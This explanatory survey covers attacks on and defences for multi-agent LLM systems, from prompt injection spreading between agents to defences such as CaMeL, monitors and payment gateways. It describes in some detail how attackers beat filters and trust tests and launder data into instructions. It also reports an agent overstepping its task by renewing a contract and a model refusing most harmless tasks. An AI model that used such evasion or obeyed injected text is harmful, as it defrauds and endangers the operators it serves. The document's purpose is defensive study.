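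*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), an AAAI conference paper, studied this kind of spread in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. Once work had begun, the researchers sent one of twelve malicious instructions to one of the other five agents. They never sent it to Deng, because Deng would probably have carried it out without spreading it. The attack succeeded if any agent ordered the laboratory robot to carry out a reaction that would cause an explosion.

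Without a defence, 42 of 180 runs (23.3%) ended in an explosion. The agents mostly rewrote the attacker's instruction instead of copying it. In one run, an agent received an urgent request to redirect resources to a customer's order and told Atlas that it was doing so. Atlas, Deng's manager, then told Deng to get the robot ready. This looked like a normal request, and a filter searching for the attacker's original words would have missed it.

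The researchers tested two defences, a warning in each agent's instructions and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having safely handled a different attack. Each had a passive version, which taught agents to refuse a malicious instruction, and an active version, which also taught them to stop it from spreading. To check whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the team gave them harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

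| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine did best on both measures. It prevented only four more explosions in 180 runs than the active warning, but the difference in cooperation was much larger. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and to 16.7% with the active one. With GPT-3.5, the warnings made explosions more common.

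Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting strange requests is an imperfect measure of teamwork. An agent that questions an odd request may be doing its job well, and the test didn't measure whether a more suspicious team finished less work. The attacks were also simple, and the models are now old. The result is still a good reason for operators to test any new warning on harmless requests as well as on attacks.

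*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks on six existing multi-agent systems. Each of its 1,356 test cases combined an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks, which entered through an agent's inputs, its role description or a message in transit. On programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attackers hijacked two of the systems, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, every time. They hijacked CAMEL 20% of the time, but CAMEL solved only 14% of the programming tasks when it wasn't under attack. It may have resisted some attacks only because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

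The same researchers also tested CORBA, an attack that uses self-spreading prompts to waste a team's computing resources. When they changed the agents' roles but not the connections between agents, an attack that had almost always worked could become largely ineffective. This may help explain why the studies of intercepted messages described earlier disagreed about whether chains or trees of agents were safer.

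### Spread through MCP and A2A

An instruction may also be able to move between systems that use different protocols. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, calls this protocol pivoting and describes four steps:

1. An agent reads a malicious instruction in outside content.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool to reach a service inside the company.
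3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because of who sent it.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

A security check limited to one protocol would detect only part of this sequence. *Protocol Pivoting* (preprint, May 2026) adds a route in the opposite direction, in which a fake agent enters through A2A and gains abilities that should be available only through MCP.

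The press covered the idea in October, when Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that agents had learned to infect each other with commands. The evidence for this is limited, because Syed describes a possible attack but doesn't measure how often an instruction gets through all four steps, and leaves the problem for further analysis.

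Antipov also reports a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox that let an attacker use a redirect to make the server contact internal addresses. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. Such a flaw could help an attacker with the second step, but it isn't evidence that an instruction has spread from one agent to another.

### How one agent can change the others' views

A false claim can spread without any instruction to repeat it. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, published in 1990, describes how people in a group influence each other's opinions. In each round, a person's new view is a weighted average of their starting view, their current view and the views of the people they listen to. The same calculation can describe how agents influence each other.

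Suppose two honest agents and an intruder discuss whether the supplier has changed banks. Each view is a number from 0 (certain it hasn't) to 1 (certain it has). The honest agents start at 0, and the intruder always says 1. Each honest agent gives weight g to its starting view and splits the rest equally between the other two participants' views. For simplicity, it gives no separate weight to its current view.

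The two honest agents are in the same position, so they always hold the same view, x. When their views stop changing, x must satisfy:

x = g × 0 + (1 − g) × (1 + x)/2

Solving for x gives:

x = (1 − g)/(1 + g)

If g is 0.5, both agents settle at 0.33. If g is 0.1, their views rise to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.74 over the first three rounds and settle at 0.82. If g is 0, they give their starting views no weight and settle at 1, the intruder's view. An agent that acts on any claim it considers more likely than not would therefore need a g of at least one third to avoid changing the record.

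Much of this movement comes from the honest agents influencing each other. If g is 0.1, an honest agent settles at 0.45 when its honest partner stays at 0. It reaches 0.82 only when the partner also starts to believe the intruder. To each honest agent, the other's view seems like a second opinion, although the other has no evidence of its own.

Adding honest agents helps if they keep some weight on what they knew at the start. With five honest agents instead of two, the final view falls from 0.82 to 0.64 when g is 0.1, and from 0.33 to 0.17 when g is 0.5. When g is 0, adding honest agents only delays the outcome. An intruder can reduce the benefit by adding false identities, as in a Sybil attack.

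### How well the model fits real agents

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the model on groups of language-model agents. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and stated how likely they thought each answer was. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer and argue against the others. The agents never saw the formula, and the researchers fitted its weights to the conversations afterwards.

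The fit was good, with average scores between 0.85 and 0.98 for each of six models on both sets of questions, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers fitted the weights to the discussion up to round 7 and predicted the last three rounds, the scores were between 0.77 and 0.97. This second test is easier than it sounds, because the agents' views usually settled within ten rounds and may have changed little by the end. The agents' stated probabilities may also differ from what they would do with access to a payment system.

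The model correctly predicted that the attacker's position would matter. In groups of six, an attacker at the centre of a star network, where every message passed through it, changed honest agents' correct answers to wrong ones 65% of the time. The rate was 33% when all the agents talked to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. An orchestrator that every other agent depends on is therefore an especially valuable target.

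*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* derives three defences from the formula: adding honest agents, making them hold more firmly to what they already know, and reducing the weight they give to the attacker. An agent that rarely changes its mind will also resist a true correction. The researchers therefore favoured the third defence and used the trust weights described earlier, which depend on ten test questions.

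An attacker can defeat this defence by answering the test questions correctly and lying afterwards. The researchers tried to counter this by updating the weights on a random fifth of the later questions. The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No trust weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, attacker passes the test | Updated weights, attacker passes the test |
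|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust weights worked well against an attacker that always lied but were worse than no weights against one that passed the test. Updating the weights repaired much of the damage, though three of the five models still did worse than they had without weights. The paper's claim that the defence holds against such an attacker is therefore too strong, although the attack was a worst case because the attacker knew which questions were part of the test.

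Updating the weights also requires questions whose answers the owner already knows. A manufacturer could test its agents on old invoices, but it can't score their answers about a supplier's new bank account until it has called the supplier to check.

### Several reports from one source

A false claim may look better supported when several services report it, even if they all got it from the same place. Boots tested whether this apparent agreement misleads agents, again using the small model Qwen3-4B. A coordinating agent saw three reports of an unsupported claim. In one version, all three came from a single publisher, and in the other, they came from several publishers that relied on the same source.

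The agent wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) with one publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) with several. The difference is too small to show that the number of publishers mattered, but it also doesn't show that agents can recognise when reports share a source. In tasks about events, the agent accepted the false claim every time with one publisher, so adding publishers couldn't raise the rate. In tasks about resources, where the rate could still rise, it went from 50.0% to 56.7%.

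The agent reached a correct, supported decision in all 60 cases where the claim was true and independent records supported it. It could use good evidence but often failed to notice when evidence was missing. A rule requiring confirmation from three agents would therefore offer little protection unless someone also checked where each agent got its information.

Boots also ran networks of twelve agents with public reports switched on or off. In both versions, the misleading material led to errors at 40.0% of the positions it could spread to. Agents could pass results to each other privately in both versions, so the equal rates don't mean that publishing is harmless. With publishing on, the agents produced 90 public reports, 21 of which contained wrong values that the agents had marked as verified. Other agents could have reused those reports after the experiment ended.

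### Cutting off suspect agents

An operator can try to contain an attack by watching how agents communicate. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links between them. A graph neural network, a model that learns from patterns of connections, looks for agents that behave abnormally. The system then restricts the messages that suspect agents can send, to keep an attack on one agent from reaching the rest.

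This approach can catch an attack that no single message reveals, such as when several agents suddenly start forwarding the same unusual request. Its main danger is false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks five honest agents in each of a job's ten rounds, has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an agent at each check, and cuts off any agent it flags. If the errors are independent, it will cut off at least one honest agent in about 39% of jobs. With a 5% error rate, that rises to about 92%.

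An and colleagues tested G-Safeguard and their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, on programming tasks. ACI-Sentinel reduces an agent's working information to what the task requires, rather than looking for suspicious agents. The table shows how many tasks each team solved with no attacker present, and how often attackers succeeded in taking over the task (hijacking), making it fail (disruption) or stealing data.

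| System and defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking | Disruption | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, no defence | 58% | 93% | 96% | 54% |
| AutoGen, G-Safeguard | 40% | 67% | 96% | 34% |
| AutoGen, ACI-Sentinel | 52% | 8% | 83% | 0% |
| AgentVerse, no defence | 60% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| AgentVerse, G-Safeguard | 47% | 33% | 75% | 56% |
| AgentVerse, ACI-Sentinel | 62% | 12% | 74% | 9% |
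| MetaGPT, no defence | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| MetaGPT, G-Safeguard | 31% | 46% | 93% | 43% |
| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

G-Safeguard reduced hijacking on all three systems, but the teams solved far fewer tasks even when nobody attacked them. Any agent it cut off in those runs had not been hijacked, so the first column roughly shows how much false alarms reduce performance. An and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard was designed for a simpler setting, in which agents have identical roles and vote on an answer. In a team like MetaGPT, where each agent does a different job, removing one can leave the others without something they need.

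ACI-Sentinel was much better at preventing hijacking and data theft, and it usually cost less. It was weaker against disruption, and apparently made disruption more common in AgentVerse. One likely reason is that disruption can work through false information about the task, and a tool that keeps everything relevant to the task would not remove it. A false bank account number, for example, would be as relevant to the purchasing agent's job as the real one.

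*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested several defences on a system of six agents. Monitoring for unusual patterns in the messages between them caught 84% of cascading attacks. As the example above shows, an operator would also need to know how often such a monitor flags honest agents before letting it cut agents off automatically.

A monitor may have trouble telling an attacker from an honest agent that disagrees with the group. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the intruder is the participant that never changes its view. An agent that has called the supplier and keeps insisting that the notice is false would behave the same way. If the others already believe the notice, a monitor that looks for stubbornness could cut off the only agent that is right.

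After a first alarm, it is safer to hold the suspected agent's messages, suspend its access to payments and ask a person to review what happened. This limits the damage without deleting useful work, but it still causes delays. It works poorly for an orchestrator, because the whole team stops if nobody can receive its messages. The operator would need another agent or a person ready to take over.

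### Correcting the copies

Cutting off an agent stops it from sending new messages but leaves the old ones in other agents' records and memories. The bookkeeping agent may still have the false account number in a report that doesn't mention the notice it came from. Telling the agent that the notice was false may not be enough, because it also has to work out that its report depends on the notice.

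Boots tested two kinds of correction on 30 networks of twelve agents. Both warned every agent that the original source had not established the claim, and both gave access to the same reliable records. The second kind also listed the later reports that had drawn on the source. The agents then had one chance to reconsider.

| Result after the correction | Named only the source | Also named the dependent reports |
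|---|---|---|
| Invalid decisions remaining | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 29 of 360 (8.1%) |
| Invalid decisions put right | 31 of 83 | 54 of 83 |
| Incorrect reports successfully amended | 16 of 63 | 36 of 63 |

Naming the dependent reports therefore reduced the remaining invalid decisions by nearly half. The improvement was statistically clear and can't be due to more agents receiving the warning, since all of them received it both times. The longer notice may have helped for another reason, such as giving the agents more relevant text. Even the better correction left 27 of the 63 incorrect reports unrepaired after one attempt.

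An operator can send such a correction only if it has a record of provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what it passed through. In the manufacturer's case, the record would connect the false notice to the supplier's file, the scheduled payment and the bookkeeping report. Nandy found that signing messages and tracking their provenance reduced injection through messages between agents by 91%, so the same records could also help prevent attacks. They still won't show where an agent used a claim without citing it.

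Clearing an agent's conversation history didn't help remove a false belief in this experiment. After a correction, agents that kept their earlier dialogue made correct, supported decisions 51.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for agents that started afresh, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Deleting the old dialogue may remove useful facts that the agent needs to recover, along with the false claims.

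None of the corrections made the agents stay within their permissions. After the misleading reports, the coordinating agents requested an unapproved action in all 90 cases under every kind of correction. Reminding agents what they were allowed to do had no measurable benefit. A gateway, a program outside the agents that compared each request with the recorded permissions, blocked all of these actions. The researcher had built it to do this in a simulation, so the result doesn't show how well a real gateway would withstand attack.

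All these results come from one small model on two kinds of fictional task, and a stronger model might repair more reports or make fewer unapproved requests. Until someone repeats the experiment with stronger models, an operator shouldn't assume that it is safe to restore an agent's access to payments after the agent has accepted a correction.

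## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some false messages will get past every check on the sender, so an operator should plan for an agent that has read one and believed it. Some defences try to keep the agent from obeying text that a stranger wrote. Others limit what the agent can do if it is deceived anyway, and these matter more when the message is a lie with no command in it.

### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

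The simplest defences change the text that the model receives. In spotlighting, the software around the model marks or encodes outside text to make its origin clearer. In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

A developer can also train the model to rank its sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues trained models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page or a tool's output. This works only if the software gives each message the right rank. If the purchasing agent's software passes A2A's "user" label on to its model, a supplier's message will rank as high as a request from the company's finance department. The operator should have the software present suppliers' messages to the model as data instead.

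These defences do well against attacks their designers have seen before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who could adapt to them, and the attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks, but it rose above 95% for both when the attackers adapted. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore commands in the data it reads, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

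Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases on teams of agents with no defence outside the model. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Fable 5's low rate may be partly due to its caution, since an agent that refuses a task can't be misled while doing it. It refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks even when no attack was present.

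Repeating the task, or sandwiching, can backfire when agents work in a team. On programming tasks, An and colleagues found that it cut hijacking in MetaGPT from 79% to 10% but raised data theft from 60% to 72%. They explain that an attacker who wants data usually hides the request inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task also reinforces the request.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that looks for injected instructions and removes or blocks them before the agent reads the text. It works without changes to the agent and can catch mass-produced attacks, such as the near-identical posts that two Moltbook accounts published within minutes. It relies on injections looking different from legitimate text.

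*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against an attacker who learned only whether each attempt had worked. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker more help, including the filter's confidence scores. The table shows attack success rates. The first two columns of results are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

| Filter | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacker, Ma and colleagues | Adapting attacker, Nasr and colleagues |
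|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | Above 90% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Not tested |

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the attacker's extra knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a score of zero against fixed attacks is little evidence of how well a filter works. With PIGuard or Protect AI, agents also completed a quarter to a half less ordinary work on every model Ma and colleagues tried, because the filters removed useful text along with the injections.

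Messages between agents are even harder to filter, because agents normally use them to ask each other to do things. When An and colleagues added the Protect AI filter to MetaGPT, the share of programming tasks MetaGPT solved when it was not under attack fell from 58% to 26%. Attackers also hijacked it 91% of the time, up from 79%.

The wording of the user's request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much they left to outside text. Some requests stated everything, such as a change to a given address. Others named the action but left the details to a file, such as "pay the bill in this file", and the most open ones told the agent to do whatever a web page listed. Against the PIGuard defense on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully stated tasks and 54.2% on the most open ones. An injected instruction in a to-do list can look like one more item,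 and the user has already told the agent to do them all.

### CaMeL

CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an injection. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which is to split an agent between one model that can choose actions and another that reads untrusted text. Suppose Dana in the finance department asks the purchasing agent for a summary of the day's supplier messages. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, the request would go through these steps:

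1. A planning model receives Dana's request and a description of each tool, but none of the messages.
2. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the messages where the planning model can't see them.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
5. The software keeps a record of what each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks that record against the operator's policies, which might forbid sending private data outside the company.

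A command hidden in a message can spoil the summary, but it can't cause a payment, because the program contains no payment step.

The protection is weaker if Dana asks the agent to deal with the messages. The planning model must then allow for what they might contain, and it could reasonably write a program that updates a supplier's record whenever a message reports new bank details. The false notice would trigger that step and supply the account number. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for cases where outside data determines which of the program's existing steps run, and they don't count it as a hijack. To prevent the false update, the operator needs a policy that keeps any account number taken from a message out of the supplier's record.

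*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured attacks of this kind, which plant false data instead of commands. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL but no policies, and 23.1% with ordinary policies. Some of the planted text misled the second model about where one piece of data ended and the next began, so it extracted the wrong value. A strict version of CaMeL, which also tracked indirect influence (for example, a value that the program chose because of something in a message), stopped every attack. The researchers say that complete policies are much harder to write for a real system than for a benchmark.

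CaMeL also depends on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, since the planning model works from them. It wouldn't have protected the agent Ash, which took orders from a researcher posing as its owner, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who can write a tool's description, as when an invented "consistency policy" led an agent to overwrite a program file.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective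 of ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of their five models.

Another design, ROPE, suits the purchasing agent better. It accepts a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if the value can be traced to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it mostly held up against attackers who adapted to it, and it lowered scores by at most 7 points. Several of those researchers also designed ROPE, however. Any rule like this needs exceptions, or the agent couldn't pay a bill whose details are in a file.

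### Tracking provenance through several agents

Giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't make the whole team safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database that also contained a planted command to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator had the records summarised without passing them to its planning model, as CaMeL requires. It then put the summary into its instruction to a third agent, which handled messaging. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction, including the summary, as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

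The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes to the next agent. They prove that it is always possible in a hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes only that a user could request a task in which one agent's request depends on data from another tool or agent, and most useful teamwork involves such dependence.

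The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planning model reads, and data, which that model can pass to tools but can't see. The software rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output, and the data carries a record of where each value came from. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 test cases for each model.

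| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The middle column amounts to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all of them through boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit the boundary between agents, so an intruder who targeted it would probably succeed more often. On AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models. The tests ran without security policies, so they show that the design blocks planted commands but not that it would block a false account number. The software can also miss some indirect influence, a weakness it inherits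 from CaMeL.

Multi-CaMeL works for a hierarchy in which each agent takes orders from one parent. A supplier's agent and a manufacturer's agent have no common parent, and neither company can inspect the other's records of where data came from. The manufacturer can still apply the principle by treating everything from the supplier's agent as data, even if a message contains instructions. Research on such exchanges is at an early stage. In their survey of agent security, Xu and colleagues rate defences for single models as well established and work on the risks of interaction between agents as largely exploratory.

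### Permissions checked outside the model

A permission check made when an agent tries to act doesn't depend on what the agent believes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system should enforce its own payment limits. Other models can review an action and suggest passing it to a person, but the guide advises against relying on them alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

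The guide's main example involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company has approved the vendor, and the amount is within the agent's limit. But a renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. Conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover the case, and an employee would probably have asked someone. An agent's permissions therefore have to specify the task as well as the system and the amount.

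For the purchasing agent, the rules in the payment system might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Allow |
| Pay an approved invoice to the account on file | Allow, up to a limit for each payment and each day |
| Propose a new bank account | Allow, but leave the old account in use until finance approves |
| Change a supplier's bank account or phone number | Refuse |

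Without the daily limit, a deceived agent could make twenty payments of $5,000 instead of one of $100,000. The last rule includes the phone number because an intruder could persuade the agent to make a harmless-looking update to the supplier's contact details, then wait for the manufacturer to call the new number about the bank account.

In the experiment by Boots described earlier, a gateway of this kind blocked every unapproved request the agents made. Such a gateway can't stop harm that the rules allow. An intruder may still get paid by sending a false invoice for a small, plausible amount, or by persuading the agent to order goods that nobody needs.

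Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to tell which agents need the most attention. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, with a person's approval or some other reliable check. The purchasing agent has all three, and it couldn't do its job without access to supplier records. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read messages only from trustworthy senders, but this is risky for the purchasing agent because the false notice may come from a supplier's stolen account. The remaining choice is to let the agent prepare changes that take effect only after a person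 confirms them.

An operator could follow the rule in every session and still lose money. For example, the agent might copy the new account number from the message into a shared note, then start a new session the next day, read the note and pay the invoice. If the operator treats the note as internal data, neither session may have all three properties. Meta advises developers to look for the whole path from untrusted input to harmful action, which would mean treating the note as no more trustworthy than the message it came from.

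OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, takes a broader approach than the Rule of Two, which Meta doesn't intend as protection against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the categories in the 2026 edition, which include goal hijacking, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, weaknesses in the supply chain and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The security company Aikido describes the principle behind the list, least agency, as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. But operators must still decide how much autonomy is necessary, whereas the Rule of Two gives a definite answer for a particular design. An operator could use the OWASP list to look for overlooked risks and the Rule of Two to decide which agents need a person's approval.

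### Confirmation by a person or through a second channel

Calling the supplier tests whether the notice is true, which none of the other defences do. It works against a stolen credential, a forged message and an honest agent passing on a lie. The caller has to use a number that the intruder couldn't have supplied or changed, such as one from the original contract.

Approval by someone in finance settles whether the company wants to make the change, but only if that person has the right information and pays attention. A design that follows Meta's rule can still go wrong, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

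Frequent requests make this more likely. Suppose an agent asks Dana to approve all 300 of its actions each day. At 30 seconds each, that takes her two and a half hours. If one action in 10,000 is fraudulent, she will see one about every 33 working days, after thousands of legitimate requests, and by then she will probably have stopped reading them. If the agent asks only about new bank accounts and unusually large payments, she may get two or three requests a week and have time to check each one by phone. OpenAI also warns that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push employees towards tools that nobody supervises.

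The content of approval requests matters as much as their frequency. If the purchasing agent writes the request, it may mistakenly report that the supplier has confirmed its new account. OpenAI recommends showing the approver what the action would change and where the money or data would go, not just the name of a familiar service. For a bank account change, ordinary software should show Dana the old and new account numbers and the message that the new one came from, without any summary by the agent.

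Checking the agent's activity afterwards is a poor substitute. Dziemian and colleagues point out that many agents show users a history of their actions, but that these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A user who sees nothing wrong in the agent's final answer also has little reason to check the history.

A second agent could review requests without getting tired, and Meta is researching agents for this purpose. But the same false notice can also deceive a reviewer that reads it. The reviewer would help more if it could see only the proposed change and the company's own records.

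### How far the false notice gets

Suppose the manufacturer has installed all these defences, and an intruder who has taken over the supplier's genuine account uses it to send the false notice. The table shows what each defence does if all the defences above it have failed.

| Defence | Effect on the false notice | What could let the notice through |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and training | None, unless the notice also contains a command | The software gives a supplier's message the rank of a user's request |
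| Filter | None, unless it spots a command | The intruder words the command as ordinary business |
| CaMeL with a policy on bank details | Keeps the new number out of the supplier's record | Nobody wrote the policy, or it has an exception for known suppliers |
| Rules in the payment system | Turn the change into a proposal | The agent still has an old permission to edit records directly |
| Call to the supplier | Reveals that the supplier hasn't changed banks | The caller uses the number in the notice |
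| Approval by finance | Rejects the change | The approver clicks without reading |
| Payment limits | Cap the loss | The intruder collects small payments for months |

If each of the first six defences independently missed one false notice in ten, only one in a million would get past them all. This notice is much more likely to get through because it contains no command, so the first two defences always miss it. That raises the chance to one in 10,000, or one in 1,000 if nobody wrote a CaMeL policy for bank details. The remaining defences also don't fail independently, since an approver who believes that a colleague has already called the supplier will look less carefully.

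A company with a small budget should therefore start with the payment rules and the phone call. They need no new research and also work against fraud aimed at human employees. Filters and marking are still worth having for an agent that reads the open web, where most attacks are crude and contain commands.

### What a platform's operator can do

The operator of a forum such as Moltbook can't control what its members' agents are allowed to do elsewhere, but it can make attacks slower, easier to trace and easier to undo.

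Rate limits slow flooding. If each account could post only once every half hour, the two Moltbook accounts that published 1,884 posts with a hidden instruction would have needed almost 20 days. An intruder with 1,000 accounts could still have finished in about half an hour, so a platform also has to limit how quickly one person can register accounts. Entry tests for agents make each account harder to create, but they don't show who controls it.

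Key rotation, or regularly replacing keys, limits how long a stolen key works. Moltbook rotated keys only after the breach. If agents renewed their keys automatically every day, a copied key would soon stop working and owners wouldn't have to reconnect anything by hand. OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials are separate jobs. An agent can continue work already under way after it loses a credential, and a token it has passed to another service can remain valid after the agent stops.

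Logs should let the operator work out who did what. OpenAI advises companies to record at least who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it and what changed. A forum would need to record the key and network address behind each post, and every earlier version of the text. Such records might have helped establish whether anyone altered Moltbook's posts while its database was open. Operators need to keep these records for some time, because an agent may store an injected instruction and act on it only later. Tran mentions reports of this happening on Moltbook. Logs can contain private messages and credentials, so OpenAI advises companies to keep the details needed for an investigation but limit the content they store.

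Quarantine means hiding a suspicious post or suspending an account while someone investigates, which preserves the evidence. Agents may have read the post before it was hidden, so the platform should also tell their owners which agents fetched it and when. The owner of a suspended agent needs a way to reach the moderators from outside the account, since an intruder may be using it.
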